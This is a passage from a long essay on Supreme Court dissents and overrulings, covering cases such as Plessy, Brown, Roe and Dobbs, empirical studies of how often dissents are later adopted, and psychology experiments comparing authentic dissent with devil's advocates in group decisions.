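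None of the six justices in the *Betts* majority was still on the Court, the last of them, Frankfurter, having retired the year before. The best evidence that the reversal reflected more than this change in membership comes from John Marshall Harlan, a conservative justice and the grandson of the man who dissented in *Plessy*. He did not accept Black's theory of the Fourteenth Amendment and thought that *Betts* deserved "a more respectful burial". But he reported that he could find no case since 1950 in which the Court had held special circumstances to be lacking. The justices who believed in the special circumstances test had kept it in name but no longer found defendants who could do without a lawyer. Many state courts had not noticed this and kept refusing to appoint lawyers.

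### Segregation, and what Harlan meant

In 1890 Louisiana required railways to carry Black and white passengers in "equal but separate" coaches. Homer Plessy, who had one Black great-grandparent, sat in a whites-only coach to test the law. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), seven justices upheld the law and one took no part. The majority reasoned that the law treated both races alike, and that if Black people felt it marked them as inferior, they had chosen to see it that way.

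The elder Harlan, a Kentuckian who had once owned slaves, dissented alone. He wrote that everyone knew the law was meant to keep Black people out of white coaches, not the other way round. He argued that the amendments passed after the Civil War had removed race from the law of civil rights. "There is no caste here," he wrote. "Our Constitution is color-blind". He predicted that the decision would prove as harmful as *Dred Scott* (1857), in which the Court had held that Black Americans could not be citizens.

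Harlan did not apply this view consistently. Three years later he wrote the Court's opinion in *Cumming v. Richmond County Board of Education*, which let a Georgia county support a high school for white girls after it had closed the one for Black children. His view of segregation had little success in court until the 1930s, when lawyers for the civil rights organisation NAACP began to attack the claim that separate facilities were equal. In 1950 they persuaded the justices that a law school Texas had set up for Black students could not match the state's main one, partly because of differences in reputation and contacts that more funding could not remove.

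In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court unanimously ended lawful segregation in public schools. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that segregation made Black children feel inferior, cited psychological studies, and rejected anything in *Plessy* to the contrary. He did not quote Harlan. Blaustein and Field (1958), in *"Overruling" Opinions in the Supreme Court*, observe that Warren carefully avoided saying he was overruling *Plessy*, so a lawyer could still have defended segregated trains. They date the overruling to *Gayle v. Browder* (1956), a case about segregated buses that the justices decided in two sentences. They also think *Plessy* had lost its force as a precedent long before, because decisions since 1927 had gradually weakened it.

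Nobody from the 1896 Court was still alive, but persuasion played a part in *Brown*. Richard Kluger's history *Simple Justice* (1975) describes a divided Court after the first hearing in December 1952. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who seemed reluctant to end segregation, died the following September, and Warren took his place. Stanley Reed, who had refused to change his mind about the flag salute, planned to dissent and gave up only after Warren had talked to him repeatedly. It is hard to know whether Reed came to believe that segregation was unconstitutional or only that a divided Court would do harm.

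Harlan's dissent supports two different rules. One forbids the government to classify people by race at all, and the other forbids it to keep one race beneath another. Louisiana's law broke both, so Harlan did not have to choose between them. This complicates the usual account, which Urofsky gives in his *Introduction* to a collection on Supreme Court dissenters, that Harlan's color-blind Constitution "carried the day".

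The two rules give different results when a government uses race to bring people together. In 2007, four justices relied on the color-blind idea in ruling against school districts in Seattle and Louisville that had considered pupils' race in order to keep schools mixed. Amar (2007), in *The Supreme Court's Problematic Use of Precedent Over the Past Term*, objects that they took Harlan's sentence out of context, from a dissent about caste. He also cites a passage that the sentence's admirers usually leave out, in which Harlan called white people the dominant race and expected them to remain so if they held fast to constitutional liberty. That passage is embarrassing, but it is consistent with wanting the law to ignore race, since Harlan may have thought that white people would stay ahead without any help from the law.

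The argument returned in 2023, when the Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, said that Harlan "knew better" than to treat laws protecting Black citizens as special favours, and quoted a dissent he had written in 1883. Chief Justice John Roberts replied for the majority, "Indeed he did", and quoted the color-blind passage from *Plessy*. Both sides agreed that Harlan had been right in 1896 but disagreed about which of his ideas the country had adopted. His words don't settle that question, because he never had to rule on a law meant to reduce segregation.

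### Abortion

Texas law allowed abortion only to save the woman's life. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), seven justices held that the Fourteenth Amendment's protection of liberty includes a right of privacy broad enough to cover the decision to end a pregnancy. They let states regulate abortion more strictly as the pregnancy advanced and forbid most abortions once the fetus could survive outside the womb.

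Byron White and William Rehnquist dissented in Roe v. Wade. White found nothing in the language or history of the Constitution to support the decision, which he called "an exercise of raw judicial power". He thought that because people disagreed deeply about abortion, they should settle it through politics. Rehnquist argued that the people who adopted the Fourteenth Amendment could hardly have meant it to forbid laws limiting abortion, since state and territorial legislatures had passed at least 36 such laws by the time the states ratified it in 1868. He also thought that dividing pregnancy into three stages with different rules was a legislator's job.

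The Court came close to overruling *Roe* in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). White and Rehnquist had two new allies by then, but Sandra Day O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and David Souter, all appointed by Republican presidents, voted to keep its core. According to a 2018 Congressional Research Service report, their joint opinion suggested that several of the justices who voted to reaffirm *Roe* had significant doubts about its reasoning. They kept it because people had relied on it, and because they feared that giving way on such a divisive question would damage the Court's legitimacy. They dropped *Roe*'s three stages and allowed any regulation before viability that did not place an "undue burden" on women.

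After that, results tended to change with appointments to the Court. In 2000 the Court struck down Nebraska's ban on a late method of abortion by five to four. In 2007, after Samuel Alito had replaced O'Connor, it upheld a very similar federal ban by the same margin. Amar calls this a complete doctrinal turn and complains that the majority would not admit it. As in the *Opelika* case, a change in one seat reversed the outcome.

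Donald Trump had appointed three more justices by the time the Court heard *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), about Mississippi's ban on most abortions after fifteen weeks. Five justices overruled *Roe* and *Casey*. Roberts voted to uphold the Mississippi law but would not have gone further than the case required.

Alito's majority opinion presents this as the correction of an error. He wrote that the Constitution does not mention abortion and that three quarters of the states had made it a crime at every stage of pregnancy by 1868. He found that *Casey* had not repaired *Roe*'s reasoning and that judges could not apply the "undue burden" test consistently. He quoted White's phrase about raw judicial power and agreed with him that voters should decide. Some people who favoured legal abortion also criticised *Roe*'s reasoning, including the legal scholar John Hart Ely,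 who wrote in 1973 that it was bad constitutional law.

Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan answered in a joint dissent that the majority had made an error where there had been none. They wrote that nothing in the law or the facts had changed since *Casey*: "All that has changed is this Court." The men who ratified the Fourteenth Amendment did not see women as equals, and women could not vote on it, so the dissenters saw no reason to let the laws of 1868 define women's liberty. They thought that *Roe* fitted with decisions protecting contraception and marriage, and that two generations of women had planned their lives around it.

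The disagreement is largely about how to read a broad term such as "liberty". Rehnquist's history is a strong argument if the term's meaning depends on what the law protected when the states ratified the amendment, but a much weaker one if later generations may apply the principle to people whom the ratifiers left out.

### Signs of a genuine correction

The Congressional Research Service lists five factors the justices weigh when deciding whether to overrule a decision: poor reasoning, a rule that lower courts cannot apply, conflict with related decisions, a changed understanding of the facts, and how much people have relied on the rule. Whether the old reasoning was poor is usually in dispute, so readers need evidence that doesn't require taking a side to tell whether an overruling corrected an error or only reflected a change of justices.

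When sitting judges change their minds, that is some evidence that the earlier decision was wrong, because giving up a published view is hard and new appointees don't have to do it. New facts or experience also matter, since they give the later court information that the earlier one lacked. Agreement between judges with different outlooks makes it less likely that outlook explains the result. If the new rule lasts, later judges have had chances to reject it and have not done so.

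| Sign | Flag salute | Lawyers for poor defendants | Segregation | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting judges changed their minds | Yes, three | None left from 1942, but later justices gave up a test they had used | None left from 1896, but Reed gave up a planned dissent | No |
| New facts or experience | Some, but the three did not cite it | Yes, two decades with an unworkable test | Yes, decades of unequal schools | Disputed |
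| Judges of different outlook agreed | Partly, 6–3 | Yes, 9–0 | Yes, 9–0 | No, 5–4 on overruling |
| New rule lasted | 83 years | 63 years | 72 years, though its meaning is in dispute | 4 years so far |

The reversal on the right to a lawyer has the strongest claim to be a correction, even though every member of the old majority had left the Court, because judges who disagreed about constitutional theory had seen the same test fail. The flag salute reversal had less agreement among the justices, but some of them had changed their minds, and the split did not follow party lines. *Writing Their Faith into the Laws of the Land* (Flynn, 2022) lists seven of the nine justices as Franklin Roosevelt's appointees, and those seven divided five to two. Stone, the original dissenter, had come to the Court under a Republican president.

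*Dobbs* looks most like replacement. Alito compared it to *Barnette*, where, he said, nothing had changed in three years except that the Court recognised its mistake. But three of the justices who recognised that mistake had made it themselves, whereas nobody who had voted as a justice to uphold *Roe* voted to overrule it. *Dobbs* may still be right, since new judges can be right where their predecessors were wrong, and anyone who accepts Rehnquist's reading of the Constitution has every reason to think that these were. However, the way the decision came about gives people who don't already accept that reading little reason to think it correct.

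### Why the signs are not proof

Every one of these signs has accompanied a decision that the Court later rejected. *Gobitis* had eight votes, and Frankfurter could point out that Charles Evans Hughes, Louis Brandeis and Benjamin Cardozo, all strong defenders of civil liberties, had seen nothing wrong with the salute. *Plessy* had seven votes and lasted 58 years. *Roe* also had seven votes and lasted 49 years. Five of those votes came from appointees of Republican presidents, while White, who dissented, had been appointed by a Democrat. Judges with different politics may still share the assumptions of their time, which is the problem of correlated errors again. A rule can also last because judges feel bound by precedent. As recently as 2019, Clarence Thomas, joined by Neil Gorsuch, doubted *Gideon*'s holding that the Constitution guarantees a lawyer at public expense.

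Judges also change their minds for reasons other than argument. Roberts, who wrote *Betts*, voted against a state minimum wage in 1936 and for one in 1937, when Roosevelt was threatening to add justices to the Court. Roberts had cast his second vote in private before Roosevelt announced the plan, but people have suspected ever since that political pressure influenced him.

New facts are hard to rely on too, because which facts matter depends on one's theory of the law. *Brown* cited studies of how segregation affected children, and critics soon questioned their methods. Few people think segregation would have been constitutional if the studies had found no harm. Alito made a similar point in *Dobbs* when he asked whether the dissenters really believed the Court had no good reason to overrule *Plessy* until Black children had suffered under it for half a century. If *Plessy* was wrong on the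 day it was decided, the Court could have corrected it the next year without new evidence.

The reasoning may also be circular, because almost everyone now approves of *Barnette*, *Gideon* and *Brown*, and it is easy to pick signs that these three happen to show. Someone who started with a different list of admired decisions might have picked different signs.

### What the written dissents added

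The outcomes might have been much the same if the dissenters had voted no and written nothing. *Betts* would probably have been overruled anyway, because its test was failing and twenty-two states wanted it gone. Black's dissent gave the Court a replacement rule, and his survey of state laws had already shown that the rule was practicable. In *Dobbs*, Alito could have found Rehnquist's historical argument in the work of legal scholars, and the votes came from appointments to the Court. The 1973 dissents did let opponents of *Roe* say that the Court itself had been divided from the start, which may have helped to keep the question open for 49 years.

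Harlan's dissent probably mattered more to lawyers than to judges. Constance Baker Motley, who worked on *Brown*, recalled that Thurgood Marshall, the NAACP's chief lawyer, used to read it aloud when he was discouraged. The campaign against segregation relied on later cases and on evidence about schools, and would very likely have gone ahead without the dissent.

Writing seems to have made the most difference in the flag salute cases, at least to the timing. Stone's dissent gave his colleagues a worked-out alternative to return to when they had second thoughts. Black, Douglas and Murphy then announced in *Opelika* that they had changed their minds, which allowed Judge Parker to count four votes against *Gobitis*. Justices on Taft's Court often kept such doubts to themselves. If these three had done the same, Parker would have had a two-year-old precedent with eight votes behind it and one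 known opponent, and he would probably have had to rule against the Witnesses. They could still have appealed, but they would have had little reason to expect a different answer.

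## How often dissents are adopted and precedents overruled

Lawyers remember Stone, Black and the elder Harlan as great dissenters largely because their side eventually won. Supreme Court justices have written thousands of other dissents, and political scientists have found that later majorities never cited most of them. The Court also seldom overrules its own decisions. When it does, a change in the justices' outlook is usually part of the reason.

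### From citation to adoption

In *How to Lose Cases and Influence People*, Hinkle and Nelson (2017) studied 5,795 dissents written between 1937 and 2014. Later majority opinions cited 923 of them (16 percent) without disapproval, according to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight* on the article. The eventual figure will be a little higher, because the newest dissents had hardly had time to be cited.

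A citation doesn't mean that the later majority accepted the dissent's argument. In *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court*, Smelcer (2015) studied the cases where adoption seemed most likely, those in which the Court overruled a decision that had drawn a dissent. She paired each dissent with the overruling majority opinion and had full data for 180 pairs from 1946 onward. The new majority cited the dissent in only 74 pairs, with approval in 46, neutrally in 26 and to reject it in two. It adopted the dissent's reasoning in at least 15 cases, explicitly in at least nine of them.

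Her examples show that a Justice can cite a dissent without adopting its legal reasoning. When the Court ended the death penalty for juveniles in 2005, Justice Anthony Kennedy cited an earlier dissent for the observation that young people have little control over their surroundings. In a 1991 case about car searches, Justice Harry Blackmun remarked that the old rules had proved as confusing as the dissenters had predicted, but he did not adopt their legal theory. Kennedy went much further in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), which struck down laws against gay sex. He quoted two propositions from Justice John Paul Stevens's dissent in a 1986 case and wrote that Stevens's analysis "should have been controlling" then and should control now.

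The table divides Smelcer's counts by Hinkle and Nelson's total. The two studies cover slightly different years, so the last three percentages are rough.

| What later happened | Dissents | Share of all dissents |
|---|---|---|
| A majority cited the dissent without disapproval | 923 | 16% |
| The Court overruled the decision it opposed | 180 | 3% |
| The overruling majority cited the dissent | 74 | 1% |
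| The overruling majority adopted its reasoning | At least 15 | 0.3% |

These counts miss some dissents that later prevailed. In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), Justices Oliver Wendell Holmes and Louis Brandeis dissented in favour of broader protection for speech. Blaustein and Field quote a 1951 opinion in which Chief Justice Fred Vinson admitted that later decisions had moved toward the dissenters' view, although no case had expressly overruled the majority's. A majority may also borrow a dissent's argument without citing it. One reason, Smelcer suggests, is that openly adopting a dissent invites the criticism that the law depends on which justices happen to be sitting. The true rate of adoption must therefore be higher than 0.3 percent, but even ten times that rate would be only about one dissent in 33.

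Majorities also cite concurrences, which are opinions by justices who agreed with the result in a case but gave their own reasons. Feldman counted 111 citations to earlier concurrences and 83 to earlier dissents in the majority opinions of the 2016 to 2018 terms.

### Memorable wording and careful argument

Hinkle and Nelson thought that a dissent can influence later judges only if they remember it. They found that dissents with more negative emotion and more distinctive words were cited more often, while positive emotion made no significant difference. They used software to count words that express emotion, and they treated the rarest tenth of words in the Court's vocabulary as distinctive. For example, "umbrella" and "rainstorm" are distinctive words in a court opinion. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg used both in dissent when the Court disabled part of the Voting Rights Act in 2013, comparing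 the decision to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet.

One of their examples is Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's dissent in a 1983 abortion case, which contained 55 negative words and 126 distinctive ones, compared with averages of 27 and 31. In it she proposed the "undue burden" test that the Court adopted in *Casey* nine years later. But O'Connor co-wrote the *Casey* opinion with two other justices, and she would hardly have needed vivid wording to remember her own test. The high counts may also partly reflect the dissent's length, since longer dissents contain more words of every kind.

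If angry or unusual wording makes later judges cite a dissent, then citation is poor evidence that the dissent was right. But justices may write most forcefully when the majority has made a serious mistake, or when the issue is important enough to come up again. Hinkle and Nelson tried to measure how strongly dissenters felt by separating those who ended with "I dissent" from those who wrote "I respectfully dissent". They found no significant link with later citation, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from that result. The blunter ending appeared in only 6 percent of dissents in the first five terms under Chief Justice Roberts.

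Smelcer's results offer more hope that good arguments win. She measured clarity with a formula that estimates reading difficulty from word and sentence length, and legal support by counting the authorities a dissent cited. Overruling majorities were more likely to cite dissents that were easier to read. The difference was modest, but it grew with the ideological distance between the dissenters and the later majority, which suggests that clear writing helps most with readers who do not already agree.

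Dissents that cited many authorities also did better in her estimates, especially with distant majorities, but in a sample of 180 pairs this difference could easily be due to chance. Smelcer calls her results mixed, partly because her theory had predicted that distant majorities would avoid well-crafted dissents. Both measures are also crude, since a bad argument in short sentences counts as clear, and citations count even when they do not support the dissent's point.

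Some justices borrow from ideological opponents. In the majority opinions that Feldman studied, Elena Kagan, a liberal, cited the conservative Antonin Scalia's separate opinions 11 times. Seven of those citations were to dissents, the most times any justice cited another's dissents.

### How long overruled decisions had stood

*Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (Spriggs and Hansford, 2001) uses a dataset of 5,971 Supreme Court decisions from 1946 to 1995. The Court had overruled 97 of them, or 1.6 percent, by the end of that period. The average decision had been in force for about 25 years, so its risk of being overruled in any one year was roughly one in 1,500.

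Pew Research Center's *Most Supreme Court rulings that were later overturned* covers 292 overruled decisions from the Court's whole history. Of these, 57 percent had stood for less than 25 years, 27 percent for 25 to 49 years and 16 percent for 50 years or more. The count leaves out decisions that the Court will overrule later, so a decision from 2000 can appear only if the Court overruled it early. It also leaves out mistaken decisions that the Court never overrules. The percentages therefore don't establish that the Court usually finds its mistakes within a generation.

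Blaustein and Field's list of 90 overrulings, which ends in 1957, shows that the time before a decision is overruled varies widely. Half of the overruled decisions had lasted no more than 17 years. The Court abandoned one after 42 days, when it reheard the case, and another after 104 years. The latter, from 1837, contained language about paupers that the Court declined to follow in 1941, saying that nobody would still seriously argue that a person without work or money was a "moral pestilence".

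The 90 overrulings covered 122 earlier decisions, because some overturned several at once. Justices had dissented from 77 of the 122, or 63 percent, and the other 45 had been unanimous. By comparison, Sunstein found that justices dissented in only 8.4 percent of cases from 1801 to 1940. Dissent became much more common after that, but even if a quarter of all decisions in the period had drawn dissents, a divided decision would have been about five times as likely to be overruled as a unanimous one.

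The dissents may not have caused this. Justices tend to disagree about hard and important questions, which are also the ones that keep coming back to the court. More than a third of the overruled decisions had drawn no dissent.

The overruling decisions were almost as divided as the ones they replaced, with justices dissenting from 54 of the 90 (60 percent). Judging by the votes, the Court was hardly more confident in its corrections than it had been in the original decisions.

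Blaustein and Field call the 90 overrulings "ninety public confessions of error". They argue that the Court must have been wrong in one of the two decisions in each pair, even if it was the newer one. The same reasoning puts a minimum on the error rate of asylum judges who disagree, but it works here only if the legal question had one right answer that stayed the same. That assumption fails for four of the 90 cases. In those, the Court had interpreted a state's law, the state's courts later interpreted it differently, and the justices adopted the state courts' reading.

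### Ideology, legal norms and criticism

Spriggs and Hansford studied why the Court overrules some precedents and not others by following each decision year by year until the Court overruled it or the study ended. Most earlier researchers had looked only at overruled decisions, so they could not tell how these differed from decisions that were not overruled. A year-by-year design can also account for changes in the Court, since a precedent that was unlikely to be overruled in 1965 might have been at greater risk by 1985.

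The Court was more likely to overrule a precedent that was ideologically further from the current justices. Legal norms also mattered. The Court was less likely to overrule decisions that interpreted a statute than decisions about the Constitution, and more likely to overrule a precedent it had already limited or criticised. The outlook of Congress and the president made no detectable difference.

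Spriggs and Hansford quote Justice Thurgood Marshall, who thought that ideology alone explained the overrulings in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). In that case, the Court overruled two decisions, four and two years old, that had kept evidence about a murder victim's character and the family's loss out of death penalty hearings. Marshall wrote in dissent that it was easy to see what had changed: "this Court's own personnel". Two members of the earlier majorities had retired, and both of their replacements voted to overrule.

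The rule that protects decisions about statutes from being overruled has little to do with whether they are right. Congress can rewrite a statute if it dislikes the Court's reading, but undoing a mistake about the Constitution takes a constitutional amendment. Justice Brandeis therefore argued that on most matters it is more important to settle the law than to settle it correctly. A Court that follows this advice will knowingly leave some errors in place, so if it overrules fewer decisions about statutes, that does not mean it got more of them right.

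The effect of earlier criticism looks more like error correction, because judges sometimes limit a rule after seeing it fail, as they did with the "special circumstances" test for appointing defence lawyers. But new justices can also limit a precedent just because they dislike it, then cite those limits as a reason to overrule it.

*The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent* (Epstein, Landes and Liptak, 2015) examines the Court under Chief Justice Roberts and identifies three problems in earlier research. First, researchers other than Spriggs and Hansford had tested only one explanation at a time. Second, studies had covered either too few cases or too many. Spriggs and Hansford, for example, included nearly every precedent of their period, although the justices rarely abandon one unless somebody asks them to, and nobody did in more than half of the cases between 2005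 and 2013. Third, counting only explicit overrulings misses the ways in which justices can weaken a precedent while leaving it formally in force. One example is *Abood* (1977), which let public-sector unions charge fees to non-members. The justices had criticised and limited it twice by 2014 but did not overrule it until 2018.

Epstein and colleagues therefore examined cases in which someone had asked the Court to depart from a precedent, and counted weakening as well as overruling. They found only inconclusive support for the claim that the Court departs from constitutional precedents more readily than from others. Criticism by lower courts and lawyers predicted departures more strongly and consistently. This could be a sign that the Court is correcting errors, since lower-court judges regularly apply its rules and are often the first to see the problems they cause. But those judges also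 have political outlooks, and lawyers may attack a precedent because they expect the current justices to listen.

The same article describes a test by Harold Spaeth and Jeffrey Segal of whether precedent changes how justices vote. If it did, justices who had dissented from a decision would follow it as precedent in later cases, but very few did. Justices thus seem to keep their earlier positions while they remain on the Court, so much of the change comes from new appointments. By this measure, the reversal by Black, Douglas and Murphy over the flag salute looks unusual.

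None of this shows that the overrulings were mistakes. Justices who dislike a precedent have more reason to look for its faults, and some of the faults they find will be real. But if ideological distance alone makes overruling more likely, a Court that moves back and forth between two outlooks will keep adopting dissents from both sides, and those dissents cannot all have been right. Learning that a dissent later prevailed should therefore raise one's confidence in it only slightly, unless there is also evidence like that in *Gideon*, where judges of different outlooks had seen the old rule fail.

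### Effects on the case at hand

Most dissents that make a difference probably do so before anyone outside the court reads them. For *When Dissents Matter*, Corley, Steigerwalt and Ward studied the justices' private papers and published opinions. They found that majorities respond to dissents that pose a particular threat to their opinions, and that careful dissenting arguments can sometimes persuade them.

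Corley and Ward (2020), in *Intracourt dialogue*, studied which dissents the majority cites and discusses in the same case. Majorities paid more attention to dissents with a negative tone, a formal and logical style and many citations of the Court's precedents. They also responded more when the dissenters included both liberals and conservatives, perhaps because such a dissent is harder to dismiss as politics. A response from the majority gives later readers both sides of the argument, though it doesn't mean that the majority changed its mind.

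A judge can also influence colleagues merely by being able to dissent. Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller tested this idea in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), using cases decided by three-judge panels of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The cases involved the *Chevron* doctrine, which told judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. When the doctrine favoured a result that the panel's majority would probably have disliked politically, panels with appointees of both parties' presidents were considerably more likely to follow it than panels with appointees of only one party's presidents.

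Cross and Tiller's explanation is that the judge in the minority can act as a whistleblower. If two judges want to ignore the doctrine, the third can threaten to write a dissent that points this out and might lead a higher court to reverse them. The two find it easier to follow the doctrine, which leaves the third with no reason to dissent. The published record would show a unanimous decision but not the threat that produced it, as in Shavell's model of the threat of appeal.

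The third judge might instead have persuaded the other two, or they might have compromised to avoid conflict. The votes alone don't show which explanation is right, and the judges' discussions are private. Whatever the reason, the makeup of panels affects many cases. If presidents of each party had appointed half of a court's judges and the court drew three-judge panels at random, about a quarter of the panels would consist entirely of one party's appointees.

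Whistleblowing works best against breaches of a settled rule, because a higher court can easily confirm the complaint, but it doesn't ensure that the rule is a good one. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so the panels that had followed it most faithfully were applying a rule that the justices now think was wrong.

### What it costs to disagree

Dissenting takes time, can infuriate colleagues and, as Hinkle and Nelson point out, creates no precedent. In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011), Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner, himself a federal appeals judge, argued that these drawbacks lead many judges to keep quiet when they disagree. They called this "dissent aversion".

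Their model assumes that a judge weighs the satisfaction and influence a dissent might bring against the work and bad feeling it causes. It predicts fewer dissents where judges are busy and where they have to work with the same few colleagues for years. In the federal courts of appeals, judges did dissent less in courts with heavier caseloads and in courts with fewer members. They dissented more in courts whose members were ideologically diverse. Majority opinions were longer when there was a dissent, which suggests that a dissent also makes work for the majority. Other judges rarely cited the dissents afterwards.

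Unanimous votes can therefore hide disagreement, as they did on Taft's Court. Suppose one judge on a panel privately disagrees in 20 of 100 cases but dissents in only five. A reader would see 95 unanimous decisions, of which 15, or about one in six, hid a disagreement. The judge would probably stay silent mostly in cases that seemed unimportant, but those cases may matter to a lower court or the losing party. Busy courts are also more likely to make mistakes through haste, and their judges may write fewer of the dissents that would reveal them.

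### Comparing a court with itself

None of the studies described here compares a court's decisions before and after it started to allow published dissents, though that comparison would be useful. The closest American event is the collapse of the norm of consensus in 1941. By Smelcer's account, justices dissented in around 60 percent of cases after that. The Court also overruled itself more often in those years. Blaustein and Field count 21 overrulings between 1941 and 1946, compared with seven from the Court's founding to the end of the Civil War.

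New justices are a more likely explanation for most of the rise in overrulings than open disagreement, which might have made old mistakes easier to attack. Franklin Roosevelt replaced nearly the whole Court between 1937 and 1943, and his appointees disagreed with many of the precedents they inherited. The rise had also begun before 1941.

Germany's constitutional court, which began to allow published dissents in the early 1970s, might offer a cleaner comparison. Because earlier disagreements were secret, researchers would need a measure available for both periods, such as how fully the judgments answered the losing side's arguments or how often the court later abandoned those judgments. They would also need a similar court that kept its votes secret throughout, to separate the effect of the new rule from other changes in those years.

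## Experiments on dissent in human groups and among language models

Psychologists can add a dissenter to half of their groups of volunteers and compare the results, which researchers can't do with a court's panels. They can also choose a task with a known answer and see whether disagreement helped a group to reach it. Computer scientists now run similar experiments on language models, the AI systems that read and write text. Most of their tasks also have known answers, so it takes care to work out what the results imply for questions that don't.

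### Dissenters and devil's advocates

In 1587 the Catholic Church began appointing someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood, a role that became known as the devil's advocate. Business schools have taught managers to do the same by appointing someone to disagree when everyone on a committee agrees. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that assigned dissent, argued on instruction, works as well as authentic dissent, argued by someone who holds the minority view. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes two experiments in which she and her students compared them.

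In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case. The researchers had chosen the case because everyone favoured a low sum, and they had written every comment each participant received from the others. In some groups, all the others seemed to agree with the participant. In the rest, one of them argued for a high sum, apparently either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases.

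Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons for the position they already held.

People might have dismissed the devil's advocate because they assumed she didn't believe what she was saying. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the researchers typed dissenting comments from a script. She was an authentic dissenter in some groups and a devil's advocate in others. Participants in the devil's advocate groups either didn't know her own view, knew that she disagreed with the position she argued, or knew that she agreed with it.

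Participants who had faced the authentic dissenter later suggested more solutions to the problem, and more creative ones. None of the devil's advocates made a significant difference, including the one who everyone knew believed her own arguments. She had the same beliefs and said the same words as the authentic dissenter, and differed only in that the experimenter had asked her to take the role.

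The experiments are good evidence that authentic dissent makes people think more broadly, but they can't show whether it makes people's answers more accurate, because neither task had a correct answer. There is no correct sum for pain and suffering, and the researchers judged the management solutions by their number and quality. The participants also only read prepared comments. A devil's advocate in a real meeting can answer questions and press a point, which might make her more effective.

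### Groups that hold different pieces of the evidence

Psychologists have used a puzzle called a hidden profile to test whether dissent leads to better decisions. Each member of a group gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts point to the wrong answer, so the group can find the right one only by pooling the rest. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985. In their experiment, 83 percent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18 percent did when the facts were divided among them.

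In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate, C, had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student saw only part of this information, in which C had three strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and only two weaknesses. When the researchers tested the material on other students, 87 percent of those with complete information chose C, compared with 11 percent of those with partial information.

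The students studied their files and wrote down which candidate they preferred. The researchers then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed, took the files away and let each group talk until it reached a unanimous decision.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all of them were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
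| They disagreed, and one of them preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All three had seen the complete file | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The most interesting groups are those whose members disagreed but were all wrong. A quarter of these groups chose C, which they could never have done by voting for one of their favourites. Their members' mistaken objections had helped them find an answer that nobody had proposed. It made no difference to the results whether one student disagreed with the other two or all three preferred different candidates.

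Video recordings of the discussions suggest how disagreement helped. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 percent of the information they had, while groups that agreed from the start talked for about 15 minutes and mentioned 54 percent. In one group that agreed, the students compared preferences, saw that they matched and stopped without mentioning any information. The more a group talked about C, the more likely it was to choose C.

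The 26 percent is about what groups would achieve by picking one of the four candidates at random. Disagreement seems to have helped these groups avoid a shared mistake without making them good at the task. The difference between 7 and 26 percent also barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 62 percent has a different weakness, because the researchers could not randomly assign students to prefer C. Students who preferred C after reading a file that made C look mediocre may have been more perceptive or more stubborn than the others.

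Later work has confirmed that groups are bad at hidden profiles. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the information. The evidence that dissent helps is weaker. Stasser and Titus looked for this effect in 1985 and did not find it. Groups that they had tried to split into two camps chose correctly 12 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for groups that they had expected to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the 1985 method often failed to produce the intended pattern of opinions. In a 2002 experiment by some of the same researchers, half of the groups in which each of the three members favoured a different option found the right answer, compared with none of the groups that agreed. But the task had only three options,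 so one member of each fully divided group always favoured the right answer.

The pilot task had a known correct answer, and the researchers told the groups so before they began. Dissent helped there by bringing out facts that only some members had. Judges on an appeals panel all have the same trial record, and philosophers who disagree about a thought experiment usually have the same description of it. Dissent would have to help them in another way, perhaps by making them notice an implication they had overlooked. Nemeth's experiments suggest that dissent can make people notice more, but not that those who notice more end up closer to the truth.

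### Why assigned dissent may help less

Nemeth's explanation is that people do not really engage with someone who is playing a part. She says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that you can't argue with a person who is pretending. Nothing you say can change a devil's advocate's position, because she didn't choose it. An authentic dissenter might be persuaded, and might also be right.

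The other members of a group can also learn something from a dissenter's readiness to speak. Dissent has drawbacks for the dissenter, in a committee as on a court, so someone who objects without being asked probably has a reason she finds compelling. If the experimenter has asked her to object, the others can't draw that conclusion, even if they know she agrees with what she says. This would explain the odd result of the second experiment, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

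Other psychologists have a higher opinion of the devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews, from 1990 and 1996, of experiments in which the technique improved group decisions. They suspect that the benefit may come from the structure it gives to a discussion. In a 2002 experiment with 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that real disagreement among a group's members was more effective than a devil's advocate at countering the group's habit of looking for information that supports the option it already prefers.

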